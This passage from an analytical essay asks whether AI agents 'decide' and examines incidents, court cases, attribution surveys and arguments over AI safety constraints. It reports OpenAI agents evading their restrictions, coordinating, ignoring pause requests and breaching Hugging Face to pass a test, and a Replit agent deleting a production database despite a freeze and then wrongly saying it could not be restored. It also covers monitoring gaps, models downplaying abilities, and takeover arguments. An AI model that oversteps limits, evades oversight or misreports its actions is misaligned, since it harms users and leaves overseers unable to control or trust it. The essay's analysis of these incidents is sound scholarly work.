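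Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to the words "cheating" and "hacking". He says that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that they were following a logical path to an outside server. He makes a good case about the restrictions and about how readily the press adopts the industry's stories of powerful machines. But a path is logical only relative to a goal, and without the aim of passing the test, it is hard to explain why a poorly restricted program would go to Hugging Face rather than any of the millions of other servers it could reach.

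"The agents decided" is incomplete too, because it leaves out decisions and oversights by people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious this was, and OpenAI resumed the tests. It also ran them without the monitoring it used on much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Fortune's wording explains why the agents cooperated but covers none of this. Altman's sentence at least keeps the "we", though it doesn't describe what happened.

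It's also unclear what acted. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described two agents, one of which had carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions. A month later, the newspaper's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, had counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The July article probably counted models as agents. OpenAI had named two models, and one model can run as hundreds of agents at once, each with its own context.

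The committee that List and Pettit describe as a group agent has a procedure that binds its members. The AI agents resembled such a group in dividing up the work and sometimes calling themselves a "swarm", but some of them blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. The evidence therefore supports "An agent kept looking because it thought the grader was strict" better than "the swarm decided to attack". Neither sentence implies feeling. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* makes the same point about "want", following the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses the word only for behaviour that can reasonably be seen as serving an aim.

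### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent wiped his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He called this "unacceptable" and promised a postmortem. Lemkin later recovered the data. Most of the rest of the public story comes from replies by the agent that Lemkin posted online.

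Those replies were inconsistent. Hackaday (2025) quotes one saying that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened" to clear it. A strict defender of the word-calculator view would recommend this kind of description, which names no actor, but it was misleading because the agent's own command had cleared the data. The agent then quoted Lemkin's written instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and said it had violated that instruction. According to Fortune, it also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

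There are good reasons not to believe the model's claim that it panicked. When Lemkin asked what had gone wrong, the model had only the replayed record of commands and error messages. It could produce a plausible story from these, but it had no memory of any state of mind. Lemkin also pushed it towards a confession. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated the agent and had it write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. After such a conversation, a model is likely to produce remorseful text whatever caused the deletion.

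The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that the database couldn't be restored because the agent had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that the restore function worked. Hackaday's article repeats the agent's error. The Stack found the function in Replit's introductory documentation, which states that it covers database changes. An agent that is wrong about something as simple as whether a backup exists is not a reliable source on its own motives. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

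An engineer most needs to know that the agent issued the command despite a written instruction, because this shows that such instructions are not a reliable barrier. "The database was deleted" leaves this out. "The agent panicked" adds nothing useful and might lead someone to look for a way of keeping the agent calm. Masad's remedies, which work whatever was going on inside the model, were to separate test databases from live ones, improve the restore function and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

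It's less clear than in the ExploitGym case that the agent decided anything, even in the functional sense. It may have run the command to get rid of an error, or it may have lost track of the freeze in a long conversation. To distinguish these explanations, Replit would have to rerun the agent many times from just before the deletion, varying the instruction and the query results. If the agent deleted the database only when the queries came back empty, that would show it was responding to the empty results, but not that it panicked.

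### Selected cases and partial records

Neither incident shows how often agents behave like this. The public hears about an agent when it does damage or when its user has a large audience, and Lemkin had a ruined database and many followers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, according to Cheung's summary of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most 3.5 per cent. These agents had reduced safeguards and many had impossible tasks, so this figure is weak evidence about an agent that books flights.

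The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies and that METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the worst. A complete log would help establish how often incidents happen, but it would help less with motives, because each incident happens once, under conditions that nobody controlled. OpenAI learned more about causes by rerunning the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions than it could have from the July records alone.

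The records are also incomplete, and interested parties chose what to publish. OpenAI's August account quotes short passages of the agents' reasoning, some with cuts. METR's count of attackers covers six days, while OpenAI's timeline of related events runs from 12 May to 19 July. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things. The incidents are good evidence that agents can pursue a course nobody chose for them. They are no evidence of what any particular agent felt, and only weak evidence of what it represented at a given moment.

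### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts must decide who is responsible even when evidence is limited. The best-known case about a chatbot began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. Its chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused it, but a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

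Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports often attribute them to the airline. He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

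The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of these. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (His sums contain two slips of ten dollars, both in the airline's favour. On the figures he lists, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

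The reasoning in this case doesn't require the chatbot to have acted. Every step still holds if the event is described as "Air Canada's website gave a customer false information", and Rivers said explicitly that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. Proving that the chatbot had acted would not have helped Air Canada, because its argument also covered human employees, and an airline normally has to pay for their mistakes whether or not they have free will.

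The decision is a poor source for claims about what language models are. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. The decision is also not a court ruling, as Business Law Today points out. Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

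### How law attributes acts without minds

Lawyers solved a similar problem for companies long ago. A company can sign a contract or fail to report a transaction only through people, so the law needs rules about whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), two investment managers bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without giving the legally required notice, and their employer's board knew nothing about it. Lord Hoffmann, for the Privy Council, treated the managers' knowledge as their employer's. He reasoned from the purpose of the statute, since a company could otherwise escape the duty to give notice by keeping its board ignorant.

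American courts have gone further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, so it could know something that no single employee did. This resembles List and Pettit's committee, which reaches a decision that most of its members reject. The judges needed only a rule that stopped the bank from benefiting from how it divided up its work, not a theory of group minds.

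A sceptic can reply that a company always has people whose states of mind can be attributed to it, while software may act when nobody is watching. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, covers such software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Two such agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or of the terms. If a flight-booking agent buys a ticket from an airline's system overnight, the traveller can't escape the contract just because she was asleep.

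In their official comments, the drafters wrote that when machines make a contract, the intention comes from the way people programmed and used them. They called the electronic agent a tool and said that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The word-calculator argument starts from the same premise, that the machine has no will. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

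Tracing a program's intention back to its programmer works best when the programmer wrote the relevant rule. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to swap ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake the other side must have known about. No person knew of the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what the winning program's author had known and expected. It found no such knowledge and ruled against the exchange. This approach relied on the programs being deterministic and doing what their author had set them to do. A language model's developers never wrote a rule about bitcoin prices, so asking what they had in mind may turn up nothing relevant.

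Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, alleging that the company had discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let him argue that Workday was an agent of the employers because, on his account, its software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying their criteria by rote. In May 2025, she allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants as well. Whether the software decides in the functional sense matters legally here, because the claim would be weaker if the software merely sorted forms, but the defendant is Workday and not the software.

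Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin turn this pattern into a general proposal in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended or knew, and they think that present AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do. A company could then escape liability by giving a program work that an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the program by objective standards, which the law already applies to people in many areas. The law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of an act, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would have to meet these standards on its behalf.

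Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program has no such fear. They would therefore compare a chatbot that invents an accusation to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. For copyright, they suggest that a company should be able to claim fair use if it has taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringement.

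*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows what Ayres and Balkin's approach could change. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and ChatGPT carries warnings about errors. She also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or knew the statement was false. Ayres and Balkin would also look for fault in the company, but they wouldn't ask what it knew about one sentence, since nobody there could have known about it before ChatGPT produced it. They would mainly ask whether OpenAI had done enough to make false accusations rare, and OpenAI might have won on that question too.

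The phrase "without intentions" concerns blame, so it does not support the word-calculator view. A program can lack the intentions that would make it guilty and still keep to a plan, in Bratman's functional sense, long enough to do harm. Objective standards make that functional description more important, because whether OpenAI took reasonable care in July 2026 depends on what it could have foreseen. The warning signs in May were of agents working around their restrictions to complete their tasks. Anyone who insisted that the models only calculated would have had no particular reason to expect them to do it again.

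## How people use the words "decide" and "act" for machines

Legislators and judges can determine whose act a purchase or deletion counts as, but jurors, reporters and customers rely on the ordinary meanings of "decide" and "act". Psychologists have begun to measure how readily people apply such words to machines.

### Robots with and without feelings

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2015) told 179 adults about Sal, a humanoid robot that behaves just like a person and finds a wallet. Some read that Sal was conscious and others that it wasn't. Agreement that Sal had free will averaged 4.98 among those told it was conscious and 2.97 among those told it wasn't. Whether Sal returned the wallet or stole it made no difference.

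For the first study in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall had 324 students at Georgia State University read about either humans or robots that acted exactly like humans. One robot yelled when a car door shut on its hand, and another hesitated between two breakfast cereals. The students attributed less free will to the robots than to the humans. It didn't matter whether the robots had learned their behaviour or been programmed with it.

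In the second study, some of the 278 students read that the robots really felt pain and emotions, and the rest read that the robots only appeared to. The first group attributed more free will to the robots, but only by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, a borderline result (p = 0.05). They didn't hold the robots more morally responsible or think them better at reasoning. Belief that the robots had emotions statistically accounted for the whole difference in attributed free will, while belief that they had sensations, such as hearing music, added nothing. Nahmias and colleagues infer that people connect free will with caring about what happens. This inference is weaker than the other findings because the experiment didn't vary emotions and sensations separately.

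Shepherd found a difference of about two points, and his wording may explain part of the gap between his result and that of Nahmias and colleagues. He said that his nonconscious robot also lacked conscious deliberation, which their descriptions didn't mention. In *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, Sytsma and Snater list dictionary definitions of "conscious", including "deliberate; intentional". Someone who reads "not conscious" in that sense will understand that the robot does nothing on purpose, and will naturally deny that it has free will. The samples and questions also differed.

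Beliefs about determinism also affect whether people consider a machine conscious. In an experiment from *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, 79 people read about a humanoid whose inputs either did or did not fully determine its behavior. Ratings of its consciousness averaged 2.71 when they did and 3.98 when they did not. People who hear that a language model is "only a deterministic program" may therefore conclude that it feels nothing, although determinism doesn't imply that.

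### What people attribute to ChatGPT

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents to rate whether ChatGPT had experiences on a scale from 1 to 100, on which 1 meant that it clearly had none. According to the University of Waterloo, two-thirds thought that ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. The Live Science headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, makes these ratings sound like firm beliefs.

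In a follow-up, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 US adults. Although 57 per cent chose a number above 1, the median answer was 6, so "some degree" can mean very little. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74 per cent of 1,736 Polish respondents attributed at least minimal consciousness on such a scale. Someone who answers 2 or 3 may only be declining to rule consciousness out.

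The same 410 people rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. The ten related to intelligence, which included choosing, deciding and planning, averaged 59 out of 100, while the ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and enjoyment, averaged 12. Many people evidently see no contradiction in saying that a chatbot can decide things without having feelings.

Participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then could change their answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the current participants' own first answers. Participants who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence took the advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience took it slightly less often. These are correlations, but they suggest that people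 worried about misplaced trust should watch words like "knows" at least as closely as words like "feels".

### Who gets the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. One experiment varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

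| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI more when it chose the means itself. Also giving it its own goal, a desire for power, made no difference to the blame. When an earlier group explained their ratings, 26 per cent of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy. People still blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, blame for the person averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI in that position.

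In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. People blamed the tool somewhat more than the model (79 against 70). Blame for the user averaged 28 instead of 50, although the user had done exactly the same thing in both versions. Describing a machine in more detail can therefore change how people judge the humans around it.

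*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of fault. Its 199 mock jurors first learned that a party is at fault only if it failed to take care, the harm would not have happened without that failure, and the harm was foreseeable. For each of two cases, they then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks on both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

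How much fault jurors assigned to the AI had very little to do with whether they believed AI has a mind. Fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency in everyday AI systems and at 0.11 with perceived experience. Two-thirds of the jurors rated AI's capacity for pain and pleasure at zero.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system can't bear legal fault and had them divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than the company. Much of this could be because jurors scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. But 26 of 95 answers gave the company less blame, and the others more, than proportional scaling would. An injured person could lose compensation this way.

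### What such surveys can settle

*AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of whether people say it is. Whether a system decides is likewise a separate question from whether people say it does. English speakers once called whales fish, but an accurate survey of that usage would not have shown whether whales were fish.

Surveys can refute one version of the word-calculator view, the claim that "the chatbot decided" is bad English. If many competent speakers say that software can decide but can't feel, then the verb doesn't imply feeling as they use it. Surveys also help predict what jurors will infer from a lawyer's choice of words. Finding out whether a particular system decides in the functional sense still requires experiments on that system.

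The words people use for machines don't always show even what they believe about them. Someone who says that their printer hates them, for example, isn't claiming that it has feelings. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a review which found that people regularly ascribe intentions and goals to artificial agents while acknowledging that the agents lack them.

### The case for restraint

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that the words "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. He recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves how the models, and the larger systems that contain them, work.

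The advice is sensible because people readily take fluent language as a sign of a mind. *LLMorphism* (2026) points out that for most of history, open-ended, responsive language came almost entirely from other people, so assuming a mind behind it was a good rule. Technical knowledge doesn't reliably prevent this assumption. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recalls the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient because of how it discussed emotions and self-awareness. It also cites evidence that phrases such as "I might be wrong" make a system seem more conscious. A developer can train a model to use that phrase more or less often, so it's a poor sign of an inner life.

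In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Matthew Shardlow and Piotr Przybyła also take LaMDA as their main case. They argue that calling such a model conscious is part of a wider problem with anthropomorphic language in research papers and journalism, where writers attribute human characteristics to things that aren't human.

Critics of this language usually assume that it changes what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either an anthropomorphic or a plain version. Before and after reading, they answered questions such as who is responsible for harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. Which version they read made no substantial difference to their answers. A separate packet of articles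 about the dangers of AI did shift opinions, so the method could detect a change.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues weakens the claim that a single article saying "the model decided" will mislead its readers. They acknowledge that a study done in one sitting can't show the effects of years of such language. The experiment also doesn't count against Shanahan's other reason for restraint, which is that precise wording helps researchers think clearly.

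Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose a compromise that keeps the everyday words. A chatbot can be said to play a character who has beliefs and wishes, without having them itself. In the simplest version, it plays one character. In a more exact version, which *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) summarizes, the model maintains many characters that fit the conversation so far.

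Role play explains the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, which reads like a line that suits the part. It explains the deletion less well, because an agent that deletes something while playing a part has still deleted it.

### What plain wording leaves out

Avoiding words for agency can make a text longer or less specific, as the paired passages used by Hou and colleagues show. The anthropomorphic passage about recommendation systems has 51 words and the plain one has 67, partly because the plain one says that companies use the systems to influence people. The extra words are useful because they identify who is responsible. In the passage about language models, the plain version is slightly shorter, but it replaces "how they think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them", so a reader can no longer tell that the puzzle is why the models produce one output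 instead of another.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) gives a clearer example of rewording that loses meaning. It quotes the title of a study, which says that language models can "downplay their cognitive abilities" to fit a persona. It calls this a "semantic shortcut" and rewords it to say that models can simulate entities with various abilities. But "downplay" implies that the model could do better, while the reworded claim would also be true of a model performing at its limit. Anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities needs to know whether a model is holding back.

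Describing a machine as an agent can also help people predict its behavior better. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that people can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with suitable beliefs and goals, an approach Dennett calls the intentional stance. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits simple models of priorities to language models' choices between two options, then tests whether those priorities carry over to new cases. It finds enough structure in the choices to support attributing a weak form of belief, though the consideration a model names as most important only partly matches the one that seems to drive its choices.

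### Three ways to rewrite one sentence

Suppose that a user asks an agent to free up space on a full disk, and it deletes the only copy of a report. A colleague says, "The agent decided to delete the file." The colleague could mean any of these:

1. "The model generated a delete command, and the harness ran it."
2. "The agent deleted the file to free up space, and would have kept it if the user had said it was still needed."
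3. "The agent chose to delete the file, and the loss is its fault."

The first sentence reports two events that can be confirmed from a log. It would be just as true if the command had resulted from an improbable token in sampling, or if the model had copied it from a web page, so it doesn't help predict which file might be deleted next. It does mention the harness, where an engineer could add a request for confirmation.

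The second uses "decided" in the functional sense. It is riskier than the original because it attributes a goal and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. An engineer could test the prediction by restarting the agent from the same point 100 times with a note saying that the report is needed and 100 times without it. If the agent deletes the report 90 times without the note and twice with it, the results support the prediction. If it deletes the report 90 times either way, the speaker should withdraw the second half of the sentence.

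The third sentence uses "decided" in the accountable sense, so no number of reruns could establish it. It commits the speaker to the view that software can deserve blame, which Himma and Véliz reject for anything that isn't conscious. People can easily use "decided" in this sense without meaning to. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one juror assigned an AI system 65 per cent of the fault for deleting a business's files because it hadn't checked with anyone first. The juror put no separate blame on the company that deployed the system, since the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion. But before a company gives a system access to files, it can test whether the system tends to delete things without checking.

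A speaker who means the second sentence can reasonably keep "decided" as shorthand. An incident report that uses the word should also name whoever gave the agent permission to delete files, which all three versions leave out.

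## Whether safety constraints must wait for free will

A company can make its agent ask permission before deleting files, whatever it thinks about the word "decide". The word-calculator argument concludes that such a rule is unjustified as long as the agent has no free will. Nobody seems to have published a full defence of this conclusion, so the premises below are a reconstruction:

1. Present language models have no free will.
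2. Something without free will can't want, decide or do anything.
3. Something that can't want, decide or do anything poses no danger of its own.
4. Safety constraints on a thing are justified only if it poses a danger of its own.
5. Safety constraints on language models are therefore unjustified until the models have free will.

The fifth statement follows from the first four. The second is false if "decide" is used in its functional sense, since a flight-booking agent can settle on a ticket in response to information and goals without any demanding kind of free will. A defender can still say that real wanting and deciding require free will. The argument then depends on "a danger of its own" meaning the same thing in the third and fourth statements. If it means a danger that comes from a thing's own will, the third is true, but the fourth would rule out brakes on lorries. If it means a risk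 of unintended harm, the fourth is more plausible, but the third is false, because a parked lorry can roll downhill.

The argument also has looser versions. Some people may mean that a system without a will can't want to do harm, and others that without a will there is nothing to constrain. Still others complain that constraints burden users to prevent an imaginary danger. Each version needs a separate reply, because someone could give up any one of them and keep the rest.

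### Whether a system must want to do harm

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came closest to the full argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. He thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also wanted companies to be free to build AI as fast as they could, but he based this just as much on the benefits he expected, competition with China, and existing laws against most of what criminals might do with AI. The toaster comparison has aged badly because OpenAI's agents, unlike a toaster, looked for ways round their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

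In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that being intelligent is different from wanting something, so a very intelligent machine need not want power. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum thread about an exchange in 2022, quotes him mocking the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters reply that he has overlooked instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. If the thesis is right, a machine could resist its owners without wanting power for its own sake.

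Some people who worry about AI also criticize the thesis. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that it is defined too vaguely to have predicted much, and that forecasts of AI takeover rely on it too heavily. That may be so, but the thesis isn't needed to explain the Hugging Face attack. The agents wanted, in the functional sense, to pass a test, and they thought the company's systems might help them do it.

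Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most stories of AI doom "preposterous", beginning with the one in which a machine uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. The machine in that story only has the goal of making paperclips, so its lack of hostile motives can't be what makes the story preposterous. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker objected instead that engineers clever enough to build such a machine wouldn't be stupid enough to give it control without testing it first. That objection assumes that engineers will apply a safety constraint.

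In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) begins his reply by arguing that each generation of models has been more capable than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, describes Alexander as believing that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend. Robbins also notes that Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

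In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the fullest recent case that AI has no wants. He thinks people confuse two kinds of goal: an animal's drives, which serve its survival and persist in every situation, and a program's narrow targets, which depend on the context and involve no sense of self. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the markings work, whereas a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Training does select among versions of a model, but Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that this selection operates on parameters and procedures, and that no whole system has to struggle to survive.

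This is a good reason to doubt that a language model fears being switched off the way an animal fears death, but a weaker reason to expect it to do no harm. Someone who loses money because of a false statement loses the same amount whether the model deceived them in Boudry's sense or only appeared to, and Boudry concedes that the appearance "can be worrying enough". He also says that these systems sit idle when nobody asks them for anything. But OpenAI's agents had been asked to pass a test, which is exactly the kind of narrow target he describes, and that goal was enough for them to act as they did.

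Boudry doesn't conclude that safety constraints must wait for free will. He is open to regulation and supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, arguing that a virus may not want to kill anyone but can still do a great deal of damage.

### Gowers's change of mind

In January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers told Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI, that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everybody. Gowers has since given up this argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he places his earlier objections among "layer-1 arguments", which occur to people first and already have well-known answers.

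Gowers now means by a want, in words that Cheung quotes, "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". The aims come from training, and he says expressly that he isn't talking about felt urges. Cheung summarizes his reasoning about extinction as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(A | K, W) × P(K | W) × P(W)

W stands for AI having wants of any kind, K for those wants including a wish to kill humanity, and A for AI having the power to carry it out. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". Suppose, for illustration, that someone agrees and puts the other two probabilities at 0.05 and 0.2, which gives a product of 0.01. A sceptic who thinks that wanting requires feeling might put P(W) at 0.01 instead, and the same two numbers would then give 0.0001.

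The sceptic has not shown that the danger is a hundred times smaller. Redefining "want" lowers the figure because the formula then counts only machines that feel desires and leaves out those that would kill people in pursuit of an aim without feeling anything. Gowers's definition doesn't prove much on its own either, because wanting to pass a test is enough for W, which leaves nearly all the uncertainty in K and A.

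The formula also leaves out deaths that an AI causes without intending to. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face, and a system that could do more damage might be just as indifferent to the people it harms.

### Hazard as the ground for constraint

People already constrain many things that have no desires. A lorry has brakes because it is heavy and fast. Drug companies have to run trials because a drug can injure the people it is meant to help. Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed around 1960 as a sedative and for morning sickness, harmed thousands of unborn children, and Congress tightened US drug laws in 1962.

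Autopilots are a closer comparison, since they steer. American rules for airlines have long set a minimum height for using one en route, generally 500 feet or twice the height the aircraft would lose if the autopilot malfunctioned, whichever is greater. If the flight manual gives a loss of 300 feet, the pilots must fly by hand below 600. Anyone who knows the height loss can calculate this limit without a theory of what the autopilot is.

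A defender could object that engineers understand how brakes and autopilots fail, while the dangers of AI are speculative. That is fair for some of the dangers, but the objection is about evidence and would apply equally to a machine with free will. Poor understanding can also be a reason for more caution. The maker of a general chatbot has no complete list of its expected behaviours, as Bucci observed of the calculator analogy, and so has to rely more on testing.

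The danger someone poses can justify constraints even if they have done nothing wrong. Health authorities may isolate a traveller with a dangerous infection, although she didn't choose to catch it and nobody blames her. Pereboom, who denies that anyone has the free will that blame requires, argues by analogy that society may detain violent criminals to protect others, but should treat them no more harshly than safety requires and should try to rehabilitate them. On his view, constraints can be justified even if free will doesn't exist.

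Whether an agent has wants in Gowers's sense affects which constraints will work on it. A fence that reliably stops falling rocks may not stop a burglar, who will look for a gap. An agent that keeps trying other routes to a goal is more like the burglar, even if it feels nothing, so a company that thinks of its agents as calculators is likely to choose the wrong constraints.

### What there is to constrain

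Constraining a person usually means stopping them from doing what they would otherwise choose. Someone might infer that a model, which chooses nothing, can't be constrained, and that talk of "restraining" it is a category mistake.

Engineers can constrain a process that has no will, as long as it could turn out in more than one way, just as a valve constrains steam. In the customer-support example, the harness could reject every credit above 50 euros, or the software could set the probability of the "issue a credit" token to zero until the customer has confirmed their identity. Both measures would limit which credits are issued, even if the model has no will to override.

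The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, distinguishes control over an AI system's motivations from control over its options. Restricted permissions limit a model's options and work the same way whatever is going on inside it. Trained refusals depend on its motivations, but they require only a disposition that training can change. A model that has learned to refuse requests for malware will usually do so, and developers can measure how often. Carlsmith argues that even a system with very alien motivations could follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter, so developers need not give it a human character first.

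Keshet denies that language models are moral agents but still talks about constraining them, so a sceptic about machine agency doesn't have to accept this version of the argument.

Legal duties fall on the people and companies that build and sell the models. The objection that only beings with free will can be constrained therefore doesn't rule out these duties, as long as the makers have free will.

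### Whether the danger is imaginary

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of machines that could destroy humanity. He says that companies have set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. Ball is suspicious of the companies' motives, and he thinks the right response is to challenge their framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

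*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) replies to the related charge that companies exaggerate the danger for profit. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

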